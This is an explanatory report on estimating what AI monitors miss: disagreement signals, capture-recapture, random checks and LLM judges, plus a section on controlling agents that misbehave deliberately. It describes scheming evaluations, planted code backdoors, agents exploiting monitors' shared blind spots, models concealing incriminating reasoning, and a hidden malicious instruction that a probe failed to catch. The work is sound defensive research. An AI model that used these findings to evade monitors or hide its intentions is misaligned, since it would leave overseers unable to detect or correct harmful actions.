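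A company could use surprise to pick cases for review from those that both monitors had passed. This might also pick many harmless cases, since an agent's command can be unusual without being dangerous. The tests covered only factual and mathematical questions, so they don't show how well surprise would identify harmful actions.

### A rise in disagreement as a warning

Disagreement can point to particular cases, and a rise in its overall rate can also suggest that a model is receiving inputs it can't handle. One method, Detectron, trains a second model to disagree with the first on new data, as in the error bound described earlier. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Detectron raises an alarm if the two models disagree significantly more than they would on familiar data.

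*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that avoids training another model for each new batch of data. The researchers train one model whose final layer represents a range of plausible settings, so they can draw many slightly different versions of it. They record how much these versions disagree with the model's usual verdicts on each of many batches of familiar data. When a new batch arrives, they measure disagreement again and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded values. With that threshold, about 5% of familiar batches will cause a false alarm.

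One test used a model trained on hospital patients aged 18 to 52 to predict who would die within 14 days. The more patients over 85 a test batch contained, the less accurate the model was and the more often D3M raised an alarm. Gradual changes in the patient population since 2017 barely affected the model's accuracy. D3M raised no alarms about these changes, but methods that measure only how much the inputs have changed raised many.

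D3M was less reliable on small batches. With 20 cases per batch, it detected 93% of harmful changes in images of tissue samples but only 25% in heart disease records, while Detectron detected 100% and 57%, respectively. D3M also doesn't yet work with language models that classify cases by following a prompt, as many AI monitors do.

A company could still count the conflicts between two such monitors. If the monitors normally disagree on 2% of sessions, the company should expect about 20 conflicts in 1,000 sessions from a new project. Thirty or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to investigate.

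This count would barely change if rare harm increased. If the number of harmful transcripts among the company's 100,000 doubled from 100 to 200, the expected number of conflicts would rise from 1,996 to 2,012, an increase of 16, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 44. The disagreement rate mostly reflects false alarms, so a rise in it is better evidence that the monitors are struggling with unfamiliar work than that agents are causing more harm.

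### Failures that cause no disagreement

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that comparing monitors' verdicts would miss. A blog post from July 2026, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, describes tests of whether AI models secretly pursue their own goals. Results from an automatic detector suggested that OpenAI's o1 did this much more often when it believed nobody was watching. The researchers nearly built on this result, but then they read the transcripts and found that some tasks began with an empty file. The detector had counted the missing contents as a violation before the model did anything. Of 712 affected sessions, 676 were false alarms. A second detector that relied on the same check would have agreed with the first on every false alarm.

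The researchers also found that the detector counted only secret actions. When Claude Opus 4.6 learned that its developers planned to deploy a harmful AI system alongside it, the detector recorded a response in 12% of sessions. In the other 88%, the model had openly objected. The researchers then built a classifier that counted both secret actions and open objections. Its results differed greatly from the detector's for Claude but hardly at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually acted in secret. Running both from the start would have produced disagreements that pointed to the problem, but the researchers thought of counting open objections only after reading the transcripts.

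Users' reactions are another source of evidence that doesn't require monitors to disagree. Sheahan found that conversations in which a user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows. Several monitors could have passed that code, but the user complained after losing the data. This approach misses harm that users don't react to, and it relies on language models to work out what went wrong, so it can also miss problems those models don't recognize. Reviewers can also read a random sample of the transcripts that every monitor passed, which is slow when harm is rare but doesn't require anyone to have noticed a problem.

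## How many failures did every monitor miss, and what can a few checked cases add?

If every monitor passes a failure, reviewers can't find it by looking at where the monitors disagree. A company can still estimate the number of these failures by extrapolating from the failures its monitors caught or by checking a random sample of the cases they all passed.

### Capture-recapture

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of all the fish. Biologists call this capture-recapture. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed the calculation for fish in 1896, and Lincoln did so independently for waterfowl in 1930.

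Two monitors can take the place of the two catches. Suppose people review every case that either monitor flags and discard the false alarms. Monitor A has found 60 real failures and monitor B has found 50, including 40 that both found:

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 40 | 20 |
| A missed it | 10 | ? |

A found 40 of B's 50 failures, or 80%. If A finds 80% of all failures, its 60 finds imply a total of 75:

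estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ common finds = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The reviewers know of 70 failures, so about 5 remain unseen. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) reach the same result in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* by filling in the empty cell, which counts the unseen failures. If the misses are independent, that cell must contain 20 × 10 ÷ 40 = 5 failures.

Two monitors are enough here, though they were not enough to calculate error rates from agreement alone, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. That leaves three unknowns (the two miss rates and the total number of failures) and three counts. But the reviewers have to check every case that either monitor flagged, including those that both flagged.

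If the monitors have no finds in common, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this by adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result, which gives 74.9 in the example. The corrected formula always gives an answer, but the answer isn't always useful. In *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies it to reviews of AI-assisted work, one review found 12 defects and the other found none. For these counts, Chapman's formula estimates a total of 12, the number already found.

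### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

Suppose there are another 20 failures of a kind that neither monitor recognises. The true total is then 95, including 25 that both monitors missed. The counts in the table don't change, so the estimate of failures missed by both is still 5.

Partial overlap has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a company had 100 harmful transcripts, and its two monitors each missed 10. The table compares the number both missed with the capture-recapture estimate.

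| Phi between misses | Actually missed by both | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | less than 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The estimate falls as the true number rises.

More monitors would find more failures, but we still wouldn't know how many remain. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, and each monitor catches 90% of the 500 easy ones and 30% of the 500 hard ones. Three such monitors find 828 failures between them: all three find 378, exactly two find 216, and only one finds 234. If we assume that their misses are independent, we estimate that 22 failures remain unseen, but the true number is 172.

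With three monitors, we can see from the counts that independence fits badly. We could instead allow any two monitors to tend to miss the same failures, and assume that this link is equally strong whether or not the third monitor found the failure. This model fits all the counts perfectly, but its estimate of 481 unseen failures is almost three times the true number. Any such method needs an assumption about the failures that no monitor found, and we can't use the failures they did find to confirm it.

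### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s to estimate how many defects are left in a program or document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested it on eight requirements documents. Each had 15 to 29 known defects and had been read by six to eight professionals. For every possible team of two to six readers, the researchers compared six formulas' estimates with the true number of defects.

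The estimates were generally too low. With three inspectors, even the formula that Briand and colleagues recommend, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, had a median error of −27%. The researchers wanted a median error within 20% and no extreme outliers, and no formula achieved this with fewer than four inspectors. One estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

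El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated teams of two inspectors in 48 settings. In the 12 settings where the inspectors were equally skilled but some defects were harder to find than others, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was 10% to 70% too low. An estimate that is too low can still be high enough to justify another inspection. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend using the formula to decide whether to inspect a document again, because it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never doing so.

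An older approach, which Mills proposed in 1972, is to plant artificial defects and see how many the testers find. If monitors catch 45 of 50 planted harmful transcripts, for example, they may catch about 90% of real ones. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Tests of monitors on constructed misbehaviour may have the same weakness.

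### Use on AI systems

Researchers still have little experience using capture-recapture on AI systems. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a version that counts the items a search has found exactly once and exactly twice, then estimates how many distinct items it has yet to find. The paper treats this estimate as a minimum that covers only items its sampling process could reach.

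A recent test of AI code reviewers suggests that assuming monitors err independently could lead us to greatly underestimate how many failures they all miss. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues had eight leading models review 265 code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. The best four models each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one flaw in common, but all eight models missed the same 23.

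A person who followed up on the models' reports might have found some of those 23 flaws. In 68% of individual misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had explained it wrongly.

### Random checks of cases that every monitor passed

The number of failures that all the monitors missed can also be estimated without any assumption about how their errors are related. Reviewers draw a random sample from the cases that every monitor passed, and read them. If a share p of those cases is harmful, the chance of finding nothing in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

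(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers check n cases and find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. If 3,000 checks find nothing, there could still be up to about 100 failures in 100,000 cases. Lowering the limit to 5 in 100,000 takes about 60,000 checks with no failures, or 5,000 hours of work at five minutes each. About 40,000 are enough if the company only wants to know about those 100,000 cases, because it already knows the results for the ones it has checked. If reviewers find one failure in n checks, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.

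Finding no harm in a sample of unflagged transcripts is weak evidence when harm is rare. If the misses of the company's two monitors were independent, they found 99 of its 100 harmful transcripts. If the company then checked 3,000 of the other transcripts and found no harm, it could rule out only that the monitors had missed more than about 100, so they might still have missed half of all the harmful transcripts. If they had missed 10, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 27% chance of including any of them.

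The 3 ÷ n limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they catch only a fraction c of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (c × n). The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, the limit after 3,000 checks that found no failures would be about 740 in 100,000 cases. If the reviewers have the same blind spot as the monitors, random checks won't reveal it.

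### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

Random samples can also help a developer decide when it has seen most of the kinds of failure that matter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 random sessions, that chance is about 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. In the paper's tests on simulated data, the average estimate was never below the true chance.

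Developers usually check such numbers repeatedly and stop when they like the result, which makes ordinary confidence limits unreliable. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a limit that stays valid whenever the developer stops. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. They drew sessions at random until the limit on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure fell below 10%.

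| | Sessions run | Checked labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Use an imperfect judge and check some sessions at random | 8,943 | 896 |
| Use the judge where its errors seem unlikely, and check the rest | 6,291 | 3,297 |

Random checks reduced the number of labels by 71% but required almost three times as many sessions. Relying on the judge where it seemed trustworthy saved no labels. Both methods that use a judge require every real failure to have some chance of being checked against ground truth, even if the judge passes the session. Otherwise the judge could keep missing the same kind of failure, and the limit would no longer hold.

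### Dividing the review budget

Reviewers who want to find failures should start with the conflicts. If the company's monitors have a phi of 0.4 for both misses and false alarms, about one in 111 conflicts is harmful, compared with one in 21,000 of the transcripts that both monitors passed. At five minutes per transcript, reviewers would find one harmful transcript for every 9 hours spent on conflicts and one for every 1,800 hours spent on transcripts that both monitors passed.

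But reading conflicts doesn't show how much both monitors miss, so some of the budget should go to agreed passes. The first few hundred checks are the most valuable. After 300 clean checks, which take 25 hours, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes another 2,700 clean checks, or 225 hours. A company that can't do this all at once could check 250 transcripts a month and reach 3,000 in a year, provided that the agents, their work and the monitors don't change much in that time.

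When the company estimates the total number of failures, it has to weight the ones that reviewers find. If reviewers check 3,000 of the roughly 98,000 transcripts that both monitors passed, each failure they find represents about 33. Finding even one would suggest that both monitors had missed more harmful transcripts than there are in the whole queue of transcripts they disagreed on.

Reviewers could sample some of the cases that every monitor passed at a higher rate, such as those that a monitor passed with little confidence. Li and colleagues' method allows this if the developer knows each case's relative chance of being chosen and no case's chance is too small. A failure found among the rarely checked cases then counts for more.

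### How many labels can a judge save?

A company might hope to get by with far fewer checked cases by combining them with a language model's verdicts on many others. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. They consider someone who wants to know how often a model's outputs are right or safe. The standard method takes the judge's average score and corrects it using the labelled cases:

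estimate = judge's average score on unlabelled cases + average of (true score − judge's score) on labelled cases

This is right on average however biased the judge is. How many labels it saves depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, ρ. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible way of combining them with the labels,

labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

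Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one-half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but rejects 100 right ones, ρ² is 0.44, so it saves up to 44% of the labels. If it misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, it saves at most 20%. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its verdicts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

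The theorem often applies to monitors when harm is rare. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, the agent is "right" 99.9% of the time, while a monitor with the same error rates as Anthropic's is right 99.6% of the time. That monitor's ρ² is about 0.14, so using it would save only about 14% of the labels needed to estimate how often the agent's commands are harmful.

In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot conversations, the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but not enough to exceed the limit when the judged model was stronger than the judge. A judge can save more if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The theorem also assumes that people choose cases to label uniformly at random. A company can do better by labelling every flagged case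 and sampling only the rest, but the 3 ÷ n limit still applies to the cases its monitors passed.

### Correcting lenient judges

Labels can also correct a judge that approves too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so they overestimated how good the feedback was.

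Jain and colleagues corrected for this with an equation for the share of a model's feedback that a judge approves:

share approved = share valid × approval rate for valid feedback + share invalid × approval rate for invalid feedback

They fitted the equation to all 196 pairs of judge and feedback writer, assuming that each judge's two approval rates were the same for every writer. They then tested it on models whose labels they had held back.

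| Method | Error in the estimated share of valid feedback |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | up to 4.8 points |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | up to 2.8 points |
| Equation, no labelled models | 15.8 points |
| Equation, five labelled models | 1.2 points |

The equation did worse than a simple vote when it had no labels, even though it had 196 observations for only 42 unknowns. Labels for just one model made it about as good as the best vote.

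The last figure overstates the correction's advantage over the two votes, because it is an average over six tests, each with one model held back, while the figures for the votes are the worst of six. The correction also requires about 5,000 labelled comments from five other models. Checking 300 random comments by the new model would also give an average error of about 1.2 points. The correction is therefore most useful to a company that already has the labels and expects to evaluate many new models.

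Correcting the total doesn't reveal which outputs are bad. All 14 judges approved the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had missed about 80% independently, they would all have approved only a few percent. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could use fewer labels by focusing on outputs the judges disagree about, but people would then never see this 26%.

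## What does this mean for monitoring AI agents that may misbehave on purpose?

AI control is safety work that aims to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. Typically, a weaker, trusted model scores the actions of a stronger, untrusted one, and people review the actions with the highest scores.

Most measurements of how monitors' errors overlap come from accidental failures, such as a model misreading a question. Past accidents are a reasonable guide to future ones if the work stays similar. But an agent that misbehaves on purpose can choose what to do and when, so its failures need not resemble earlier ones. Zanolini (2026) points out in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that whoever chooses the case also chooses which monitors fail, limited to the failures they can bring about.

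Monitors can have a low average correlation and still be vulnerable to this. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of past harmful cases, including every case of one rare kind that makes up 0.1% of all the harmful cases. If their other misses are independent, phi on harmful cases is about 0.01, so the monitors look almost independent. But if an agent caused only that rare kind of harm, both monitors would miss all of it.

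How closely the monitor is related to the agent also matters. AI judges tend to approve mistakes they would make themselves, and a monitor from the agent's own family might likewise accept the agent's excuses for a risky action. A copy of the agent could even share its aims. Control researchers therefore prefer monitors that are too weak to pursue hidden goals.

### Apollo Research's comparison of 16 models

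In July 2026, Apollo Research measured how much leading models' errors overlap when the models monitor coding agents. Its researchers took real coding sessions, some from inside the company and some from a public collection, and had a language model insert failures into them. There were five kinds of failure: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems. A filter then removed sessions that looked implausible, leaving 2,904.

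Sixteen models scored the sessions for severity from 1 to 10. They were given the kind of failure to look for, but not its location or intended severity. The reference scores came from the chain of models described earlier, which was also given the details of the inserted failure.

Apollo calculated a model's error on each session by subtracting its score from the reference score. The correlation between two models' errors was as high as 0.78 within the Claude family and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 count as only about 1.1 independent models under the formula for the effective number of votes.

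Claude Sonnet 5's and Claude Opus 4.8's rankings of the sessions had a rank correlation of 0.93. No model's correlation with the reference was above 0.90, so if the two models' departures from the reference were unrelated, their correlation with each other should be at most about 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90). The two models' rankings therefore share something that the reference lacks. Both models may be making the same mistakes, or they may both be right where the reference is wrong.

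Averaging scores from different providers brought the rankings closer to the reference. The correlation was 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone, 0.91 with GPT-5.5 added, and 0.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro added as well. Running one model several times helped less, because repetition removes random variation but not consistent bias, such as the Claude models' tendency to discount violations. Averaging two cheap models often worked better than running an expensive one once. The cheap pair that Apollo recommends costs about 4 cents per session, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8.

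The gains from mixing providers are small, and Apollo notes that they are upper bounds, because it chose the best panels using the same sessions it tested them on. The reference scores came from models, so a monitor could do well by sharing those models' biases. Mistakes in the reference scores also inflate all the correlations, as in the earlier résumé example, but that doesn't readily explain why the correlations were higher within the Claude and GPT families.

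The study also provides little evidence about deliberate misbehaviour. Another model had inserted the failures, so the agents were not trying to hide anything. Apollo measured how well the models graded severity, but left measuring the models' misses and false alarms for later work.

### When mixing models does not help

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open models from nine families as monitors for deliberate sabotage and found no measurable benefit from mixing families. The test set contained 1,375 short programs. In 172 of them, an AI model had planted a backdoor, a flaw that lets the program pass the visible tests but makes it fail on a hidden input.

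Jha paired monitors with a second monitor of similar skill, from either the same family or a different one, and found no measurable difference in detection. On a scale where guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1, the best single monitor scored 0.803 and the best pair 0.808, a difference small enough to be luck. When Jha chose monitors using one set of backdoors and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and a panel of three scored 0.723.

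Disagreement was a poor way to choose which monitors to combine. Skilled monitors agreed because they found the same backdoors, while weak monitors disagreed because they made different mistakes. A panel of three monitors chosen only for their disagreement scored 0.068, barely better than guessing.

The two studies may have reached different results because Apollo's best models were about equally good, whereas some of Jha's monitors were little better than guessing. Chen found a similar pattern on exam questions. Across all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models, a majority vote on the harder benchmark was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member. But when the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model.

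Panels built from a single model family can also be good value. Koran and colleagues (2026), whose data Jha reused, built twelve monitors from one small model by varying the prompts and the fine-tuning. They found that 94.6% of their varied five-monitor panels beat a single stronger model at about the same cost. Jha used a stricter test, comparing each panel with its own best member.

Jha's monitors had at most 32 billion parameters and looked for only one kind of sabotage, so the results may not apply to the strongest models or to long agent sessions. Still, they suggest improving one monitor before adding another. Changing the prompt alone raised one model's score from 0.069 to 0.228.

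### Combining verdicts on a fixed budget

Any rule can catch more harm by flagging more sessions, so rules should be compared at the same reviewer workload. Suppose a company has time to review false alarms on 1% of its harmless sessions. That is about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 sessions, or 83 hours of reading at five minutes each. The company has three equally good monitors that each give sessions a suspicion score, and each alone would miss 10% of harmful sessions at that false alarm rate.

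The table shows how many harmful sessions three rules would miss if the scores followed bell curves and the monitors' errors were independent. Each rule's threshold is set to use exactly the 1% budget.

| Rule for sending a session to review | Missed, if all three monitors can recognise the harm | Missed, if only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor flags it | 0.6% | 18% |
| At least two monitors flag it | 0.1% | 89% |
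| The average score is high | less than 0.01% | 60% |

Averaging works best for harm that all the monitors can recognise, because it cancels out their random errors. But if only one monitor recognises the harm, the other two lower the average and usually outvote it under a majority rule. The any-flag rule is much safer in that case, even though each monitor needs a stricter threshold to stay within the budget.

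Deliberate misbehaviour is more likely than a familiar accident to be noticed by only one monitor. A company could therefore use most of its review budget on sessions with a high average score and reserve the rest for sessions that one monitor rates as extremely suspicious.

False alarms add up quickly under an any-flag rule. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) considers a harmless task with ten chances to trigger an alarm, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If the chances are independent, the task triggers at least one false alarm 40.1% of the time. Otherwise, the figure could be as low as 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, or as high as 50%, if no two ever do. The same calculation applies to ten monitors that read the same session and to one monitor that checks ten commands.

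The company should therefore set its thresholds by running the whole system on complete harmless sessions. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent sessions to find a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires at least 299 sessions.

### What every monitor misses

Suppose 4% of harmful cases are invisible to every monitor, and each monitor misses 10% of harmful cases in all. Each one then misses the invisible 4% plus another 6%, which is 6.25% of the cases it could have caught. If those other misses are independent and any flag triggers a review, the share that m monitors all miss is

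share missed by all = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625^m

Two monitors together miss 4.4%, three miss 4.02%, and ten miss 4%. The second monitor catches more than half of what the first misses, but the other eight catch almost nothing more.

Phi between any two of these monitors is 0.375 on harmful cases. The same phi could arise without any invisible cases if some cases were harder to catch than others. The table compares the two situations. In the second, each case's chance of being missed is drawn from a beta distribution.

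| Number of monitors | All miss: 4% of cases invisible | All miss: difficulty varies gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 4.02% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 4.00% | 0.5% |

A company cannot tell these situations apart by measuring pairs of monitors, yet with ten monitors, one company would miss eight times as much harm as the other. To find out which situation it is in, a company has to test larger panels on cases it knows are harmful, including invisible ones.

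A less accurate monitor can be the better addition if it catches cases the others miss. Suppose a new monitor recognises the invisible cases but misses half of all the others. It misses 48% of harmful cases on its own, but together with one of the original monitors it misses only 3%, which is less than ten of the original monitors miss together.

### When an added monitor can help

According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), adding a monitor to a panel increases what the panel can distinguish if and only if the new monitor can tell apart two cases that no existing member can. The theory describes each monitor by which cases it can tell apart. If nothing a monitor perceives differs between two cases, it must give them the same verdict. A panel can tell two cases apart if at least one member can.

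Suppose an agent issues the same command to delete a file in two sessions. In one session the file is temporary and no longer needed, and in the other it contains test results showing that the agent's work has failed. Monitors that read only the command must give both sessions the same verdict, so each monitor is wrong about one session. Adding models from other companies won't help if they also read only the command. A monitor that sees the file's contents might be able to tell the sessions apart.

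Unlike error correlations, this condition does not depend on how common each kind of case is, so it still applies when an agent chooses its cases. It also fits Apollo's finding that running the same model repeatedly adds little.

The condition has practical limits. A monitor may notice a difference between two cases and still give the wrong verdict on both. The theory also assumes a monitor either can or can't tell two cases apart, and it doesn't predict how much harm an added monitor would catch. Nobody can list every pair of cases that a monitor confuses, but a company could build matched pairs like the two deletions and check whether a new monitor can tell apart any pairs that its current monitors confuse.

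### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text as well as the actions. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tests eight combinations of monitor and test environment, giving the monitor only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. Reading only the actions was never the best approach and was the worst in five of the eight combinations.

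More information didn't always help, though. Reading all the reasoning and actions was best in only one of the eight combinations. The agents often mentioned their harmful task openly, and some monitors took this as a sign that the user had asked for it. In the other seven combinations, it was best to have one model pick out suspicious excerpts and another judge the agent using only those excerpts and a description of its main task.

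*CoT Red-Handed* likewise found that reading an agent's reasoning helped when monitoring actions alone was unreliable, but sometimes misled monitors about obvious sabotage. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), it helped when the agent revealed its harmful task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its commands. Mahran's condition describes pairs of cases like this, in which the actions look the same and only the reasoning differs.

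The benefit depends on agents continuing to reveal their intentions, and newer agents may reveal less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes avoid detection when testers ask it to.

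Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google DeepMind has also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparisons of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but they use different tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell whose models' reasoning helps a monitor most. A company would need to repeat the comparison for each new agent, since results from older models may overstate the benefit of seeing the reasoning.

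### Reading internal activations

A monitor can also use a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in these numbers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes were about as good as medium-sized language models at identifying conversations in which a mistake might cause serious harm, and used much less compute. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91. The paper leaves open whether activations reveal any dangers that text does not.

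Gao gives a reason to doubt that a model's activations contain entirely new information. The model computes them from its input, so a perfect monitor that saw the whole input would get no further information from them. Activations may still be easier for real, imperfect monitors to use. In two of Gao's tests, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, adding activations to the visible text substantially improved detection, and the combined monitors caught 64% and 72% of the target cases.

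Another of Gao's tests shows why a high AUC isn't enough. A probe had to predict whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in data the agent had read. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more sessions than reviewers could read.

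### Reading records the agent cannot change

An agent writes its own reasoning, so it may be able to make that reasoning misleading. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of information can hide only what none of the other sources reveals. This holds only if the model cannot alter the other sources and someone checks whether all the sources are consistent. A system log that the agent cannot edit is one such source. Activations also count, but only to the extent that the model cannot shape them.

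In Zanolini's experiment on approving payments, twelve small monitors from four model families each checked a payment against one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. When false evidence led monitors to approve a fraudulent payment, those monitors had all read the same source, so the sources determined which monitors failed together.

Zanolini then compared rules for approving payments. One required approval from monitors that had read at least two different sources, and the others counted votes regardless of source. The two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. However, no rule for combining the twelve language models worked against every attack in the study. Adding a simple program that compared the payment details with the records made a reliable rule possible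 for those attacks.

This supports using different inputs more strongly than Apollo's small gains support using different models, but payments are an especially favourable case. Payment details can be checked against independent records, and the monitors only had to decide whether a payment matched those records. For a coding agent, a server's log can show which files the agent deleted, but usually not whether the user wanted them deleted.
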